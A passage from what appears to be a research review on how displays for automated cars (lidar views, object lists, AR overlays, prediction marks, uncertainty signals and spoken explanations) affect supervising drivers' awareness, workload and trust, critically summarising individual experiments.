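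The combined display added video to the lidar display and also moved the virtual viewpoint from 7 metres above the vehicle, looking forward and down, to 11 metres above it, looking straight down. Part of the improvement could therefore come from the angle. The results still suggest that novices find a point cloud much easier to use when they can compare it with an ordinary picture.

*Bird's Eye View Effect on Situational Awareness in Remote Driving* (Boker and Lanir, 2023) compared a normal front view with two layouts that added a bird's-eye view. The added view did not improve situation awareness and sometimes made important features harder to perceive. Kuczma and colleagues argue that results from people watching a scene may not apply to people steering. A supervising driver watches for long periods and steers only occasionally, so neither experiment matches the job well.

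The type of task can also change which display people prefer. In *Vision in Action* (2025), eight people controlled a robot through a virtual-reality headset, using either a rendered point cloud or stereo video. They took slightly longer with the point cloud but had less motion sickness, and six preferred it. That advantage would matter much less in a car, because the driver already has a clear view through the windshield.

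*What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, a review of remote operation, cites emerging evidence that the remote operator's task is fundamentally different from driving inside the vehicle. Because the display replaces the remote driver's view of the road, the driver can study it closely and does not have to match a point cloud to the scene outside a windshield. The need for that matching is one of the main drawbacks of putting a point cloud on a dashboard.

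### Object lists

Drivers do not have to recognise shapes in an object list, because the detector has already named each object. Anyone who can read can understand an entry that gives a pedestrian's position and walking speed. The confidence value is the exception, because without an explanation a driver may take 0.82 to mean that the car has an 82% chance of avoiding the pedestrian, when it is only the detector's score for the object.

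A full entry of about 17 words, though, takes about four seconds to read at four words per second. In that time, a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers about 40 metres, so it would pass a pedestrian 14 metres ahead before the driver finished reading about her. Abbreviations would shorten the entry, but the numbers would still change as the driver read them.

Working out how objects relate to each other is even slower. To learn from a list that a van hides a pedestrian, the driver has to compare their positions and imagine the line of sight between the pedestrian and the car. A list of 15 entries has 105 possible pairs. A top-down drawing of the same data shows these relationships at once, although the driver still has to match it to the road. Sorting the list by distance or time to collision would help the driver find urgent entries, but would also turn the list into a simple risk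 display.

These estimates come from arithmetic rather than measurements of drivers. One of the remote-driving systems that Kuczma and colleagues reviewed combines a detailed map with an object list. Its developers tested it in a driving simulation, but the review does not give the number of participants. A list is probably more useful for an engineer who wants to know, after a drive, why the car ignored an object.

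### Showing whether the radar is certain

A display can also report the state of a sensor instead of its measurements. Yan, Baumann and colleagues tested this in *Spatial Visualization of Sensor Information for Automated Vehicles* (2019) with 17 licensed drivers, but excluded two because of technical problems. Participants watched 15-second videos of a car approaching an obstacle on a two-lane rural road. Sometimes another vehicle was oncoming or starting to overtake from behind. After each video, a static screen appeared and participants pressed a key to stop, drive around the obstacle or take over control.

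One version of the screen had no sensor information. Another used a tick or cross to show whether the front and rear radar readings were certain. The most detailed version kept these symbols and added triangles around the car to show each radar's range, colored green for certain readings and red for uncertain ones. Each participant made 36 decisions with each version.

Average reaction time rose from 1.84 seconds without sensor information to 2.98 seconds with the symbols and 4.36 seconds with the triangles, the most detailed version. At 100 km/h, the car's speed at the start of the scenario, it travels about 70 metres in the extra 2.5 seconds between the first and last of these times. Participants chose to take over more often with the triangles than without sensor information, and to drive around the obstacle less often. Ratings of trust, acceptance and usability did not differ significantly.

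The researchers did not assess whether each decision to take over was correct, so more of these decisions may not mean safer driving, even at Level 2. The triangles affected choices more when one radar was certain and the other uncertain than when both were in the same state. If participants had simply become more cautious as the sensors became less reliable, the effect should have been greatest with two uncertain radars. There were too few trials to test this pattern statistically, so it could be due to chance.

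The participants never had to brake or steer, and they made their choice after the video had ended. The longer reaction times therefore measure how long people take to read the screen and decide when they aren't driving. A driver who also had to watch traffic might take longer or ignore the triangles.

### What training changes

A short introduction can teach people what a symbol means without teaching them to notice when something is missing. In *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation interface*, Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues (2020) showed 80 participants videos of the driver's view, including the instrument cluster, in a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class with Level 2 features active. Half saw a simple layout and half a complex one. Half also received an orientation to the display beforehand.

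The orientation helped participants recognise when lane centring was temporarily inactive and understand why. Neither the orientation nor the simpler layout helped them recognise when adaptive cruise control had not yet detected a car ahead. According to NOLN's *IIHS Report*, most participants struggled with this situation whether or not they had received training. Missing it is more dangerous than missing inactive lane centring, because the car will not slow down for a vehicle it has not detected.

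A raw display could reveal such an omission, but only to someone who knows what the data should look like, which probably takes practice with the particular sensor. *Nighttime human-supervised drone-delivered automated external defibrillators* includes interviews with drone pilots who described a "learning curve" in reading thermal images, especially when judging surface textures and landing sites. Drivers could likewise learn that a thin cluster of points is normal for a distant pedestrian, or that the sensor is not faulty when a car's far side is missing. It is unknown how many hours this would take, or whether drivers could then read the data at a glance.

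### Drive.ai's passenger screen

Drive.ai, a company that ran self-driving cars in Texas, tried to make lidar data readable without training. The Drive's *Drive.ai Software Lets Users 'see' like a Semi-Autonomous Car* describes how the company adapted Director, an interface developed at MIT, to show detected objects to an engineer during test drives. The passenger screen initially had an engineering style too, but the designer who led its revision wanted something friendlier and less intimidating.

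The revised screen had a panoramic camera picture at the top, with cars marked in blue and pedestrians and cyclists in yellowish green. Below it was a view built from the lidar data. Passengers could identify an object in the familiar picture and then look for it among the lidar points. They could also change the viewpoint or open a map. To develop the screen, the designer rode with passengers in Texas and with test participants in California and asked what they found clear.

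The designer reports that 98% of riders said they "felt safe" and hopes that the new screen contributed. There was no control group of riders who saw the old screen or no screen, so the figure cannot show whether the new screen made a difference. It also measures reassurance, which was the goal for passengers but is not evidence of good supervision.

The layout is still a sensible way to introduce raw data, and Kuczma and colleagues' results with combined video and lidar are consistent with this. But a supervising driver has to compare both pictures with the road, so may do better with the camera picture alone.

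### The missing comparison with supervising drivers

A literature search in October 2026 found no experiment in which supervising drivers used both a raw display and a processed overlay of the same traffic. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) reviews earlier work on head-up displays, light strips and windshield AR, but those studies compare different kinds of processed information. A car manufacturer may have run such an experiment without publishing it.

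Night vision research comes closer in one respect, because the participants were driving. After an assessment by experts, 15 experienced drivers tried six prototype systems on the road. The most suitable systems identified objects automatically, gave warnings when something happened and placed their displays unobtrusively. How easily drivers could understand the information and find the obstacle in the real scene also mattered. This favours processed displays for drivers already doing a demanding task, but the prototypes differed in their sensors, image processing and displays, so the advantage cannot be attributed to object marking alone. The drivers were also controlling the car themselves, and the results do not show how well someone supervising automation would notice an object the system had failed to mark.

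## Camera and windshield overlays that mark objects, predictions and risks

The simplest processed overlay colours each detected object by its class. Overlays with more interpretation also show what the system expects road users to do, the path the car plans to take, or which people look dangerous. Each addition usually puts more marks in the driver's view, and some experiments also compare marks on the windshield with those on a tablet. An improvement can therefore come from the position of the marks, their number or the processing used to produce them, and only a few comparisons separate these causes.

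### Colouring detected objects

Object classes have no standard colours. For their 2021 studies, Colley and colleagues analysed 157 papers on semantic segmentation for automated cars. Fifty contained an example image, and these images did not share a colour scheme.

Viewers can also read more into a colour than it encodes. The visualization in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust* (Colley, Rädler and colleagues, 2022) coloured pedestrians and cyclists red to show their class. One participant liked the red for "signaling that the car perceived them as a risk", although the software had not assessed risk. A driver could likewise conclude that cars coloured blue are safe.

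The 2021 simulation used five videos. Four showed moving road users marked in colour, either on a tablet or directly in the view through the windows (augmented reality, AR), with or without coloured signposts. The fifth had no marks. Overall, the tablet produced significantly more workload than AR. Mean NASA-TLX workload was 7.36 when only moving road users were marked on the tablet, 5.91 when only they were marked in AR, and 5.70 when AR marked signposts as well.

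The researchers list no significant difference in workload between the ride without marks and any other ride. The experiment therefore supports AR over a tablet, but it does not show that AR makes a ride less demanding than one with no overlay.

Participants also rated their understanding of the situation higher with AR than with the tablet (14.4 against 12.6), and the attention they supplied lower (17.3 against 18.3). That is a clear gain for a passenger, but less clearly one for a supervising driver, who has to stay attentive even when the marks look convincing. One participant felt safer and more in control with the marks, and described being "alert at every encounter" without them, which is the alertness a Level 2 driver needs.

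The simulation coloured every object correctly. The second study used real street footage, and the segmentation model made mistakes. The overlay still raised self-rated awareness, because participants felt they understood more and were more attentive. Workload was 8.05 without the overlay and 8.85 with it, but the differences in workload and trust were not significant. Some participants complained about flicker.

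Participants rated the car's ability to recognise objects higher with the overlay than without it, even though the overlay displayed its errors. Viewers can evidently still come to believe that the car detects a lot when the overlay is imperfect. The second study compared AR marks only with an unmarked view, so it does not show whether AR's advantage over a tablet holds on real footage.

### Tested awareness in clear weather and fog

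Lindemann, Lee and Rigoll (2018), in *Catch My Drift*, tested what people knew about the traffic and asked how aware they felt. The 32 participants sat in a driving simulator with stereoscopic projection and a steering wheel that had no effect. Each participant experienced four automated city drives of about three minutes each, two in clear weather and two in fog that limited visibility to about 50 metres. In each kind of weather, one drive had the full windshield interface and the other had only basic information such as speed and navigation.

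The full interface outlined possible threats in yellow and direct threats in red, placed coloured cubes above vehicles that behaved unusually, and drew arrows on the road to show oncoming traffic. When the car had to brake hard, a bar on the road showed where it would stop. Fixed panels showed the speed limit, the right of way and the system's confidence. The researchers tested awareness with a version of SAGAT, the pause-and-question test, that paused each drive at planned moments instead of random ones.

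| Visibility | Correct answers, basic display | Correct answers, full interface |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 50% | 70% |
| Fog | 39% | 65% |

Both improvements were significant. Participants with the full interface in fog scored higher than those with the basic display in clear weather. The researchers had also expected fog to reduce awareness less when the interface was on. The average drop was smaller, at 5 percentage points instead of 10 or 11, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42).

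The test favoured the interface in some ways. Several questions asked why the car had braked or what it would do next, and the display could supply much of the answer. Participants asked to identify threats earned points for correct answers but lost none for false ones, so a display that led them to name more objects could raise their scores without improving their judgement. The simulation also supplied the position of every road user, so the display could mark pedestrians whom the fog hid from participants, whereas real fog can degrade camera images too.

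The self-ratings also improved, but they became a poor measure of what participants knew. Across all drives, people who felt more aware tended to score higher on the test, with a correlation of 0.45. With the full interface on, Lindemann and colleagues found no significant correlation between total self-rating and test score. In clear weather with the interface on, participants who thought they had perceived more tended to score slightly lower. A good-looking overlay can apparently make people feel aware whether or not they are, so the rise in self-rated awareness in the 2021 real-footage study may overstate how much more those participants noticed.

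### When a box helps and when it hurts

The participants in these experiments were passengers. *Effects of Augmented-Reality-Based Assisting Interfaces on Drivers' Object-wise Situational Awareness* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) instead tested 20 regular drivers as they supervised Level 2 automation in a simulator. They had to watch the traffic and press the brake pedal if they wanted to take over. The simulated automation replayed a recording of an expert driver's route.

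At each test intersection, the car stopped and waited while other road users passed. The display drew red boxes around selected pedestrians and blue boxes around selected cars. The researchers froze the scene, removed all road users and asked participants which areas had contained pedestrians or vehicles. Each drive had pairs of matching intersections, and the scene froze before the boxes could appear at one and one second after they appeared at the other. Some pairs had no boxes, for comparison. Intersections had about five road users in light traffic and about ten in dense traffic.

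Across all the objects tested, drivers correctly reported 60% with boxes and 52% without, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.14). The average concealed opposite effects:

- In light traffic, a box improved awareness of a pedestrian crossing the far side of the intersection (p < 0.0001).
- In light traffic, it also helped with a car at the far right (p = 0.02).
- In dense traffic, boxes reduced awareness of cars in the centre of the view (p = 0.02).

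Gao and colleagues suggest that a box helps drivers notice a distant pedestrian, whom they could easily overlook, whereas they would notice a car straight ahead without one. In dense traffic, drivers already have a lot to process, and the boxes may add to that load. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not measure workload directly.

Eye tracking gave it only limited support. In light traffic, drivers looked longer at the far pedestrian when a box marked that pedestrian. Across all objects, however, looking time correlated only weakly with correct answers (r = 0.12), accounting for little more than 1% of the variation in awareness.

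The gain for the far pedestrian is unlikely to be due to chance. The losses for the central cars are less certain, because the researchers ran many tests on a small group. The car was standing still, and drivers saw the boxes for only one second. The experiment tested only perception, so it does not show whether drivers would have predicted a dangerous movement or braked in time. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that a box around an object always makes a supervising driver more aware of it.

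### Predicted movements

A box marks a pedestrian the system has detected. The driver also needs to know whether she will cross, so some overlays add a mark showing the system's prediction. In 2020, Colley, Bräuner and colleagues tested such marks in virtual reality with 15 passengers (*Effect of Visualization of Pedestrian Intention Recognition on Trust and Cognitive Load*). Each passenger took five five-minute rides, one without marks and four with different displays.

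The AR version placed a circle above each detected pedestrian's head. The tablet version showed a schematic drawing of the street, with circles in the same colours. In the simpler colour scheme, purple meant the system had recognised the person's intention, and yellow meant the intention was unclear. The more detailed scheme replaced purple with dark blue for someone who would cross and light blue for someone who would stay on the pavement.

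The simpler scheme showed passengers that the system had made a prediction but not what the prediction was. One participant called this useless because a driver could not tell whether the prediction was wrong and might not be able to intervene fast enough.

Average workload was lowest with detailed AR marks, at 2.99 on a 20-point scale, and highest with the simpler marks on the tablet, at 5.51. Trust was higher with AR than with the tablet, and higher with the detailed scheme than with the simpler one. Average trust was 3.86 without marks and 5.33 with detailed AR marks. One participant said that passengers using the tablet had to search for the matching pedestrian in the street and sometimes did not have enough time.

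Every pedestrian's path was set in advance in the simulation, so the display could show their intentions correctly, although the researchers had it display "unclear" for a few encounters. Passengers therefore had little reason to distrust the marks. A real predictor makes mistakes, so a supervising driver will sometimes see a light blue circle above someone who then steps into the road.

### Adding predictions and the car's planned path

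The 2022 study by Colley and colleagues combined three layers on video of a real city ride: coloured objects, predictions for other road users, and the car's planned path. Switching each layer on or off gave eight versions. The researchers assigned each of 216 participants to one version and asked them to imagine sitting in a highly automated car.

A neural network predicted whether pedestrians would cross, and coloured circles showed the result. The researchers drew arrows by hand to show the expected paths of other vehicles and the car's own path, using colour to indicate how certain each path was. Those parts of the study therefore show how people react to plausible arrows, not to the output of a working planner.

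| Layer added | Trust (1–5) | Mental workload (1–20) | Agreement that there were too many marks (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured objects | no significant effect | no significant effect | no significant effect |
| Predictions | no significant effect | rose from 9.89 to 12.40 | rose from 2.53 to 4.16 |
| Planned path | fell from 3.54 to 3.11 | no significant effect | no significant effect |

No layer raised trust on average. These effects come from comparing all versions that had a layer with all those that did not. Individual versions did not differ significantly in trust or workload, perhaps because each group had only about 27 people.

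Displaying predictions also lowered participants' opinion of the car. They rated its recognition of pedestrians at 4.51 out of 7 with predictions and 5.65 without, although the ride was the same. They also rated its steering slightly lower with predictions. The researchers suggest that viewers compared the displayed predictions with their own guesses, which takes effort and exposes errors, and that a bad impression of the predictions then lowered their opinion of the car's other abilities.

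The study's main interpretation is that people trusted the car too much when they saw no marks, and that the imperfect marks corrected this. That may be right, but lower trust is better calibrated only if the original trust was too high, and the study did not measure how well each person's trust matched the system's performance. A halo effect would be poor calibration, because mistakes about pedestrians are weak evidence of how well the car steers.

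When the display showed the car's planned path, participants felt they understood the situation better if it also coloured the objects the car had detected. An arrow that bends left makes more sense if the display also marks the cyclist on the right.

Colley and colleagues recommend offering all three layers together and letting users switch them on or off. They argue that clutter did not significantly increase cognitive load, but this is hard to reconcile with the workload increase of about 2.5 points from predictions, the layer that produced the clutter. Showing all three layers could still help teach people about automation before they drive, as the researchers also propose, but it would be a poor default for someone who has to supervise the automation at the same time.

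The 2020 and 2022 results seem to conflict, since prediction marks helped in virtual reality and hurt on real footage. The 2022 paper compares its trust scores of about 3 with the 5.33 from 2020, but the comparison is invalid because the 2022 scale ended at 5. The difference in what passengers were shown is more useful. In 2020, they saw correct intentions for pedestrians only, while in 2022, they saw a real network's mistakes and arrows for vehicles as well. The experiments differed in too many other ways to show which of these differences mattered.

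### Risk marks that respond to the driver's gaze

A risk annotation directs the driver to watch a person instead of showing that the person may cross. The head-up display in *Visionary Co-Driver* by Xiang and colleagues marks risky vehicles and pedestrians differently, and reduces each mark once the driver has looked at it.

A hollow red triangle marks a danger on the road. Yellow corner brackets mark a risky pedestrian at the roadside, leaving the person visible inside them. If the driver has not yet looked at a risk, an arc of the same colour as its mark points towards it from near the edge of the display. When an eye tracker detects that the driver's gaze has reached a mark, the red triangle shrinks or the yellow brackets turn into a small solid triangle, and the arc disappears.

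This is a sensible way to limit clutter, but a driver might glance at a pedestrian, judge that she is waiting and look away just before she starts to walk. The display would already have reduced the pedestrian's mark. It could enlarge the mark again when the risk changes, but the published design does not describe this.

The researchers tested the display with 41 drivers, 36 of whom provided valid eye-tracking data. The participants were young and inexperienced, with an average age of 21.6, under two years of driving experience and about 400 kilometres of driving a year. They sat in a mock cockpit and watched clips of real traffic with each of three displays: basic driving data, the same data plus warnings about vehicles, and the full display, which added pedestrian warnings. Each clip stopped at a chosen point, and participants answered questions about the risks. The system's measured processing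 speed was too slow for the marks to have come from live analysis.

| Display | Pedestrian questions answered correctly | Workload score |
|---|---|---|
| Basic data | 55% | 10.19 |
| With vehicle warnings | 60% | 6.14 |
| With vehicle and pedestrian warnings | 67% | 9.86 |

The type of display significantly affected answers about pedestrians (p = 0.01), whom the full display was designed to mark. The benefit was not significant for answers about vehicles, other road features or all objects combined.

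Xiang and colleagues write that workload did not differ significantly between the displays, yet they report p = 0.02, which would normally count as significant. The averages suggest that warnings about vehicles alone reduced workload and that adding warnings about pedestrians cancelled that reduction, but the paper reports no comparisons between pairs of displays that could confirm this.

Participants found the full display more novel and stimulating than the vehicle warnings but gave it a lower average score for clarity (0.67 against 1.18). The eye measures compared, such as fixation duration, did not differ significantly. The experiment supports marking risky pedestrians, but it cannot show whether shrinking the marks after a look helped, because no condition kept them the same size.

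Some displays also tell the driver what to do. Colley and colleagues describe an outdoor experiment in which drivers saw one of two AR warnings about pedestrians: a shadow on the road showing where the person was heading, or the word "BRAKE". Drivers stopped farther away with either warning, but "BRAKE" also caused unnecessarily hard braking, which could endanger people in the car behind. A mark that shows the reason for concern lets the driver choose how hard to brake, but may take longer to read.

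### Position, number of marks and processing

Most of these comparisons changed more than one property of the display:

| Comparison | What changed |
|---|---|
| AR or tablet, Colley and colleagues, 2020 | Position and type of picture |
| AR or tablet, Colley and colleagues, 2021 | Position and probably the width of the view |
| Simple or detailed intention colours, 2020 | Processing |
| With or without signposts, 2021 | Number of marks and classes |
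| With or without predictions, 2022 | Number of marks and processing |
| Basic or full interface, Lindemann and colleagues | Number of marks, their positions and processing |

The evidence is most consistent for placing marks on the real scene, which produced less workload than placing them on a tablet in both studies that compared the two. But the tablet in the 2020 study also replaced the street with a drawing, and Colley and colleagues say they cannot be sure whether participants disliked the drawing or the need to match it to the road. Feedback in the 2021 study included a suggestion to use a fish-eye lens for the tablet, so its view may have been too narrow. Results for AR marks on a windshield also may not apply to annotated camera views on a screen, or vice versa, even if the same software draws both.

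In the 2021 simulation, adding signposts increased self-rated understanding from 13.0 to 14.0 across both displays, but improved usability only with AR on the windshield. A windshield can therefore have room for more marks than a centre screen, at least for a passenger.

The comparison of intention colours is the clearest test of processing. Both schemes put one circle above each pedestrian, but the detailed scheme also showed what the person was likely to do. This raised trust with no reported effect on workload, though with only 15 participants the study could easily have missed a moderate one. The result leaves open the possibility that predictions increased workload in the 2022 study because they added so many circles and arrows, rather than because people find predictions hard to understand.

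### Tuning a display to each user

If the right amount of information varies from person to person, software could adjust the display for each one. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* tested this in 2026 with 74 online participants over three days. They acted as passengers in a Level 4 car and did not have to supervise it.

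The display had 16 adjustable settings. Seven of them turned features on or off: coloured objects, pedestrian intentions, other vehicles' predicted paths, the car's own path, the area covered by data from connected vehicles, cars hidden behind obstacles, and the car's status. The other nine controlled transparency or size.

The tuning method, multi-objective Bayesian optimization, works in rounds. A participant watches a ride with one design and rates it for qualities such as trust, perceived safety and workload. The software builds a statistical model of how the settings affect the ratings, then uses it to choose the next design, balancing settings likely to rate well against settings that have barely been tested. Because the goals can conflict, the software looks for designs in which no rating can improve without another getting worse.

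Participants could complete up to 20 rounds on the first day. The seven switches alone allow 128 combinations, so the software has to estimate most of them from a small sample.

The study compared six starting conditions. One had no visualization, one used the average of eight experts' designs, and one let participants design their own. In the other three, the software began with random settings, the experts' design or the participant's own design. After the first day, the researchers randomly chose whether participants with a visualization would continue tuning or keep their current design.

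On the first day, ratings were close across all the conditions, so tuning gave little advantage. Continued tuning over the following days improved ratings of workload, trust, predictability, perceived safety, appearance and acceptance. Each of the six conditions had only about 12 of the 74 participants on average, and most of these groups then split in two. People may also rate a display more highly because it keeps responding to their opinions.

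The larger problem for a supervising driver is that the software treated higher trust as an improvement, whether or not the car deserved it. If visible recognition errors reduce a participant's trust, the software might raise the ratings by making the coloured objects nearly transparent or switching them off, which would hide the evidence the driver needs. Tuning the display for supervision would require a measure of performance, such as how often the driver notices that the car has missed a pedestrian.

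In the 2022 study, trust fell from 3.54 to 3.11 when the planned path was shown, so these figures do not support switching on the planned path to raise trust. The 2026 paper also contradicts them by stating that the 2022 study found an increase in trust.

### Showing less and the hazards left unmarked

The argument for marking only some objects is that marks can add to drivers' workload and that drivers would notice some objects anyway. Showing predictions made the 2022 display more demanding, and boxes around central cars seemed to reduce awareness in dense traffic. In a design survey by Lindemann and colleagues, most of the 51 participants said they would feel safer with more information, but they were unwilling to give up a clear view of the road for it.

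Gao and colleagues propose choosing which objects to mark by how likely drivers are to miss them. Based on their results, a display would mark a distant pedestrian in light traffic but not an obvious car ahead. A lorry braking directly ahead may be both the greatest danger and the easiest object to see, so a rule based only on visibility could leave it unmarked. A safe rule would have to be based on both danger and visibility.

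Drivers may also think the car has not detected an object if the display leaves it unmarked. Colley and colleagues assumed this, and their simulation results fit it. Participants rated the car's recognition of signposts lower when AR marked only moving road users than when it marked signposts as well, even though the simulated car was no worse at recognising them.

That inference can help a supervising driver. Suppose a car passes 100 pedestrians, detects 90 and misses 10. If the display marks every detection, every unmarked pedestrian is one the car has missed, and an attentive driver can prepare to brake. If the display marks only the 10 detected pedestrians with the highest risk, 90 are unmarked, and the driver cannot tell which 10 of them the car missed. Selective marking reduces clutter, but it also takes away one way to discover silent failures.

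Marks might also draw attention away from unmarked hazards nearby. The intersections in the experiment by Gao and colleagues included other road users, but the analysis covers only the ones they chose to mark. The test by Xiang and colleagues comes closer to measuring the effect, because its vehicle-warning condition marked vehicles but not pedestrians. Participants in that condition answered 60% of the pedestrian questions correctly, compared with 55% when the display marked nothing, so there was no sign that the vehicle marks distracted them from pedestrians. However, they watched short clips and expected questions, which probably encouraged them to search the whole scene. A driver might rely more on the marks after an hour of uneventful supervision.

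A display could instead put a faint outline around every detected road user and reserve strong colours for the risky ones. The 2020 study by Colley and colleagues similarly used an unfilled circle to mark pedestrians the system had detected but whose intentions it could not yet predict. Faint outlines would let a driver check for pedestrians the system had missed while keeping urgent marks prominent. But they would have to be visible against a bright street without adding much clutter, and the driver would still need to notice anyone without an outline.

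## Displays of uncertainty, perception errors and generated scenes

An unmarked pedestrian is a useful clue only if the marks show the detector's real output, including its mistakes. If designers draw a tidy street that hides those mistakes, a driver who checks the screen sees an empty kerb where the detector has missed someone. But showing every mistake, including those that don't affect how the car drives, can worry people needlessly. *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that mistakes a van for a bus. The car would stop behind either, but someone who learns of the mistake may trust it less.

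A hidden miss can lead to a collision, while a harmless error usually just makes the driver glance at it and lose some confidence. But a driver who has seen dozens of harmless errors may stop reacting to errors at all.

### What an uncertainty display can reveal

An uncertainty display shows the system's estimated uncertainty about its perception or driving. The estimate can apply to the whole car, one function such as steering, or a single object. The display is useful only if the estimated uncertainty tends to be higher when the system is wrong.

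Marking uncertainty object by object helps with doubtful detections but not with complete misses, which are usually more dangerous. For example, when a parked van half hides a pedestrian, the detector may find her with a confidence of 0.30. The display can then draw her box with a dashed line, so the driver knows to check. If the detector misses her completely, it produces no confidence value for her, so the display has nothing to draw.

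An uncertainty signal for the whole car can help when the software misses an object entirely, if the software recognises the conditions that cause this, such as fog or a dirty camera. The driver then knows to watch the road more carefully, but doesn't know where to look. The signal does not activate if the system assigns high confidence to a wrong result, for instance because an object in the road resembles nothing in its training data.

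Uncertainty warnings can also appear too often. If a driver sees 40 in an hour and needs to intervene once, 39 of them require no action. Raising the threshold might reduce the total to ten, but could also remove the one warning the driver needed.

### Why trust rose in one study and fell in another

*Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025) summarises the conflicting results of early experiments on uncertainty displays. Trust and situation awareness improved when Beller and colleagues (2013) used human-like symbols to signal the system's limits, but trust fell when Helldin and colleagues (2013) showed reliability as a bar. Peintner and colleagues (2022) later found that both bars and percentages lowered trust and increased interaction time compared with no uncertainty display.

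Jansen and colleagues suggest that the bars may have lowered trust because they were too abstract to show why the system was uncertain. This explanation fits the later result with bars and percentages. But a human-like symbol doesn't have to show the cause of the uncertainty either, so abstraction is probably not the whole explanation.

The conditions in a test can also decide whether trust rises or falls, even with a perfect display. Imagine a driver who believes that the car copes with 90% of difficult moments in any weather, when it actually copes with 99% in clear weather and 60% in fog. An ideal uncertainty display would move the driver's trust to 99% in clear weather and 60% in fog. If 80% of the difficult moments in a test happen in clear weather, average trust rises:

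0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 60% = 91.2%

If half of them happen in fog, average trust falls:

0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 60% = 79.5%

The driver's trust is equally well calibrated in both tests. This may not explain why the results of Beller and Helldin differed, but it shows why a change in average trust is a poor measure of how well an uncertainty display works. Researchers need to compare trust with the system's performance in each situation.

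People also need to be able to check what a display shows. Jansen and colleagues cite work by Woide and colleagues (2022) in which a bird's-eye view of detected vehicles built trust only when users could compare it with what they saw outside. Showing vehicles that did not exist undermined trust. A driver can check an object mark in the same way, but cannot check a figure such as "70% reliable" by looking outside.

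### A heartbeat, light and seat vibration

In *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, Kunze (2019) studied uncertainty displays for people who do something else while the car drives but must take over if it reaches its limits. The first display was in the instrument cluster. Omeiza and colleagues describe it as an animated heartbeat that showed several levels of uncertainty.

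In a driving simulator, the heartbeat animation in the instrument cluster improved trust calibration and situation awareness, which Kunze tested by asking participants about the traffic. But participants checked on the system more often and found the ride more effortful. People can notice changes in the animation only by looking at it, so anyone doing another task has to keep interrupting it to check.

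Kunze's follow-up conveyed uncertainty through light at the edge of the driver's view and vibration in the seat, which people can notice without looking directly at a display. A simulator study compared these signals with the heartbeat display. Eye tracking and workload ratings indicated that the new signals reduced the effort of monitoring, and driving performance and trust data indicated that the benefits of communicating uncertainty remained.

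Omeiza and colleagues make the stronger claim that the peripheral display decreased workload and improved takeover performance. Kunze reports that the benefits were maintained relative to the visual display. The cautious interpretation is that moving the signal out of the instrument cluster made monitoring easier without making takeovers worse.

A Level 2 driver should be watching the road and has no other task to return to, so fewer monitoring glances are not necessarily an improvement. Seat vibration lets the driver keep looking at the road. However, the driver may come to treat a still seat as permission to look away, even though the seat would also stay still when the system is confident but wrong. Vibration meant only as a general warning also does not show which pedestrian to watch.

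Kunze also studied displays that report uncertainty separately for different driving functions. Such a display could show, for example, that uncertainty is high for steering but not for speed. Another simulator study indicated that designers should pay particular attention to workload when adding this kind of detail.

To reduce the extra workload, Kunze developed an augmented reality concept and asked people to sort visual effects from low to high uncertainty. Participants ordered changes in colour hue and several kinds of animation consistently, and preferred them to other effects. The sorting task shows which signals people understand, but not whether they would notice them in traffic. Hue would also be hard to combine with the overlays described earlier, which already use it to show whether an object is a car, a pedestrian or a sign.

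### Spoken explanations that reveal harmless errors

Omeiza and colleagues tested how passengers respond when they hear about perception errors that do not affect the driving. The 39 participants, 28 of them licensed drivers, wore a virtual-reality headset in a simulator for three rides of roughly four to five and a half minutes in a Level 4 car. The car announced objects and gave reasons for its actions, and participants could not take over.

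On one ride, the explanations were deliberately general, which could hide classification errors. They called a pedestrian a "road user" and a bicycle a "vehicle", and mentioned traffic lights without giving their colour. On the other two rides, the wording was specific enough to expose errors. On the ride with few errors, one of 22 explanations was wrong, calling a car a van. On the ride with many errors, 12 of 24 were wrong. One called a pedestrian a cyclist, and another said that a green traffic light was off.

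The car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions on every ride. Participants pressed a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe, and after each ride they answered questions on seven-point scales.

| Average result | General wording, errors hidden | Specific wording, few errors | Specific wording, many errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
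| Feeling of wanting to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses per ride | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

The paper's results do not support its abstract, which states that passengers felt safer with specific explanations when errors were few, and less safe with general explanations that hid errors. Perceived safety differed by only 0.04 points between the general explanations and the specific ones with few errors, which was not significant. The general explanations averaged about a point higher than the specific ones with many errors, but this difference was not significant either. The only significant difference the paper reports for perceived safety is between few and many revealed errors.

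The evidence on anxiety is clearer. Participants felt more anxious when they heard many errors than when they heard few (p = 0.01) or when general wording hid the errors (p = 0.003). They also felt more like taking over with many errors than with general wording (p = 0.017), but this feeling did not differ significantly between many and few errors (p = 0.61).

The most worrying result for a supervising driver is that passengers felt about as safe and calm with vague explanations as with specific ones that were nearly all correct (first two columns). One participant said that general words made it feel as if the vehicle had "a better understanding of the surroundings". A manufacturer could apparently make a weak perception system seem competent by describing the street less precisely.

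The discomfort caused by visible errors can also be useful. During the ride with many errors, one participant wanted to look at the buildings but kept watching to make sure the car made the right decisions. Having to monitor the car spoils the ride for a passenger, but a Level 2 driver is supposed to do it.

The participants' worry may have been reasonable. The experimenters knew that the errors would not affect the simulated car, but the participants could not be sure of this. If a real car's display repeatedly shows working traffic lights as off, the driver has good reason to be cautious at the next junction. An ideal display would reveal only errors that affect the driving, but software that could reliably identify those errors could often correct them too.

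These results may not apply fully to visual displays. A spoken sentence is hard to ignore, but a driver could easily overlook a van drawn in the colour for buses. The eye-tracking results are also weak evidence. The researchers measured how far each participant's gaze was from that of one researcher who already knew the rides. They write in their discussion that this distance was greatest on the ride with many errors, but in their table that ride has the smallest average.

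### Three days with an imperfect overlay

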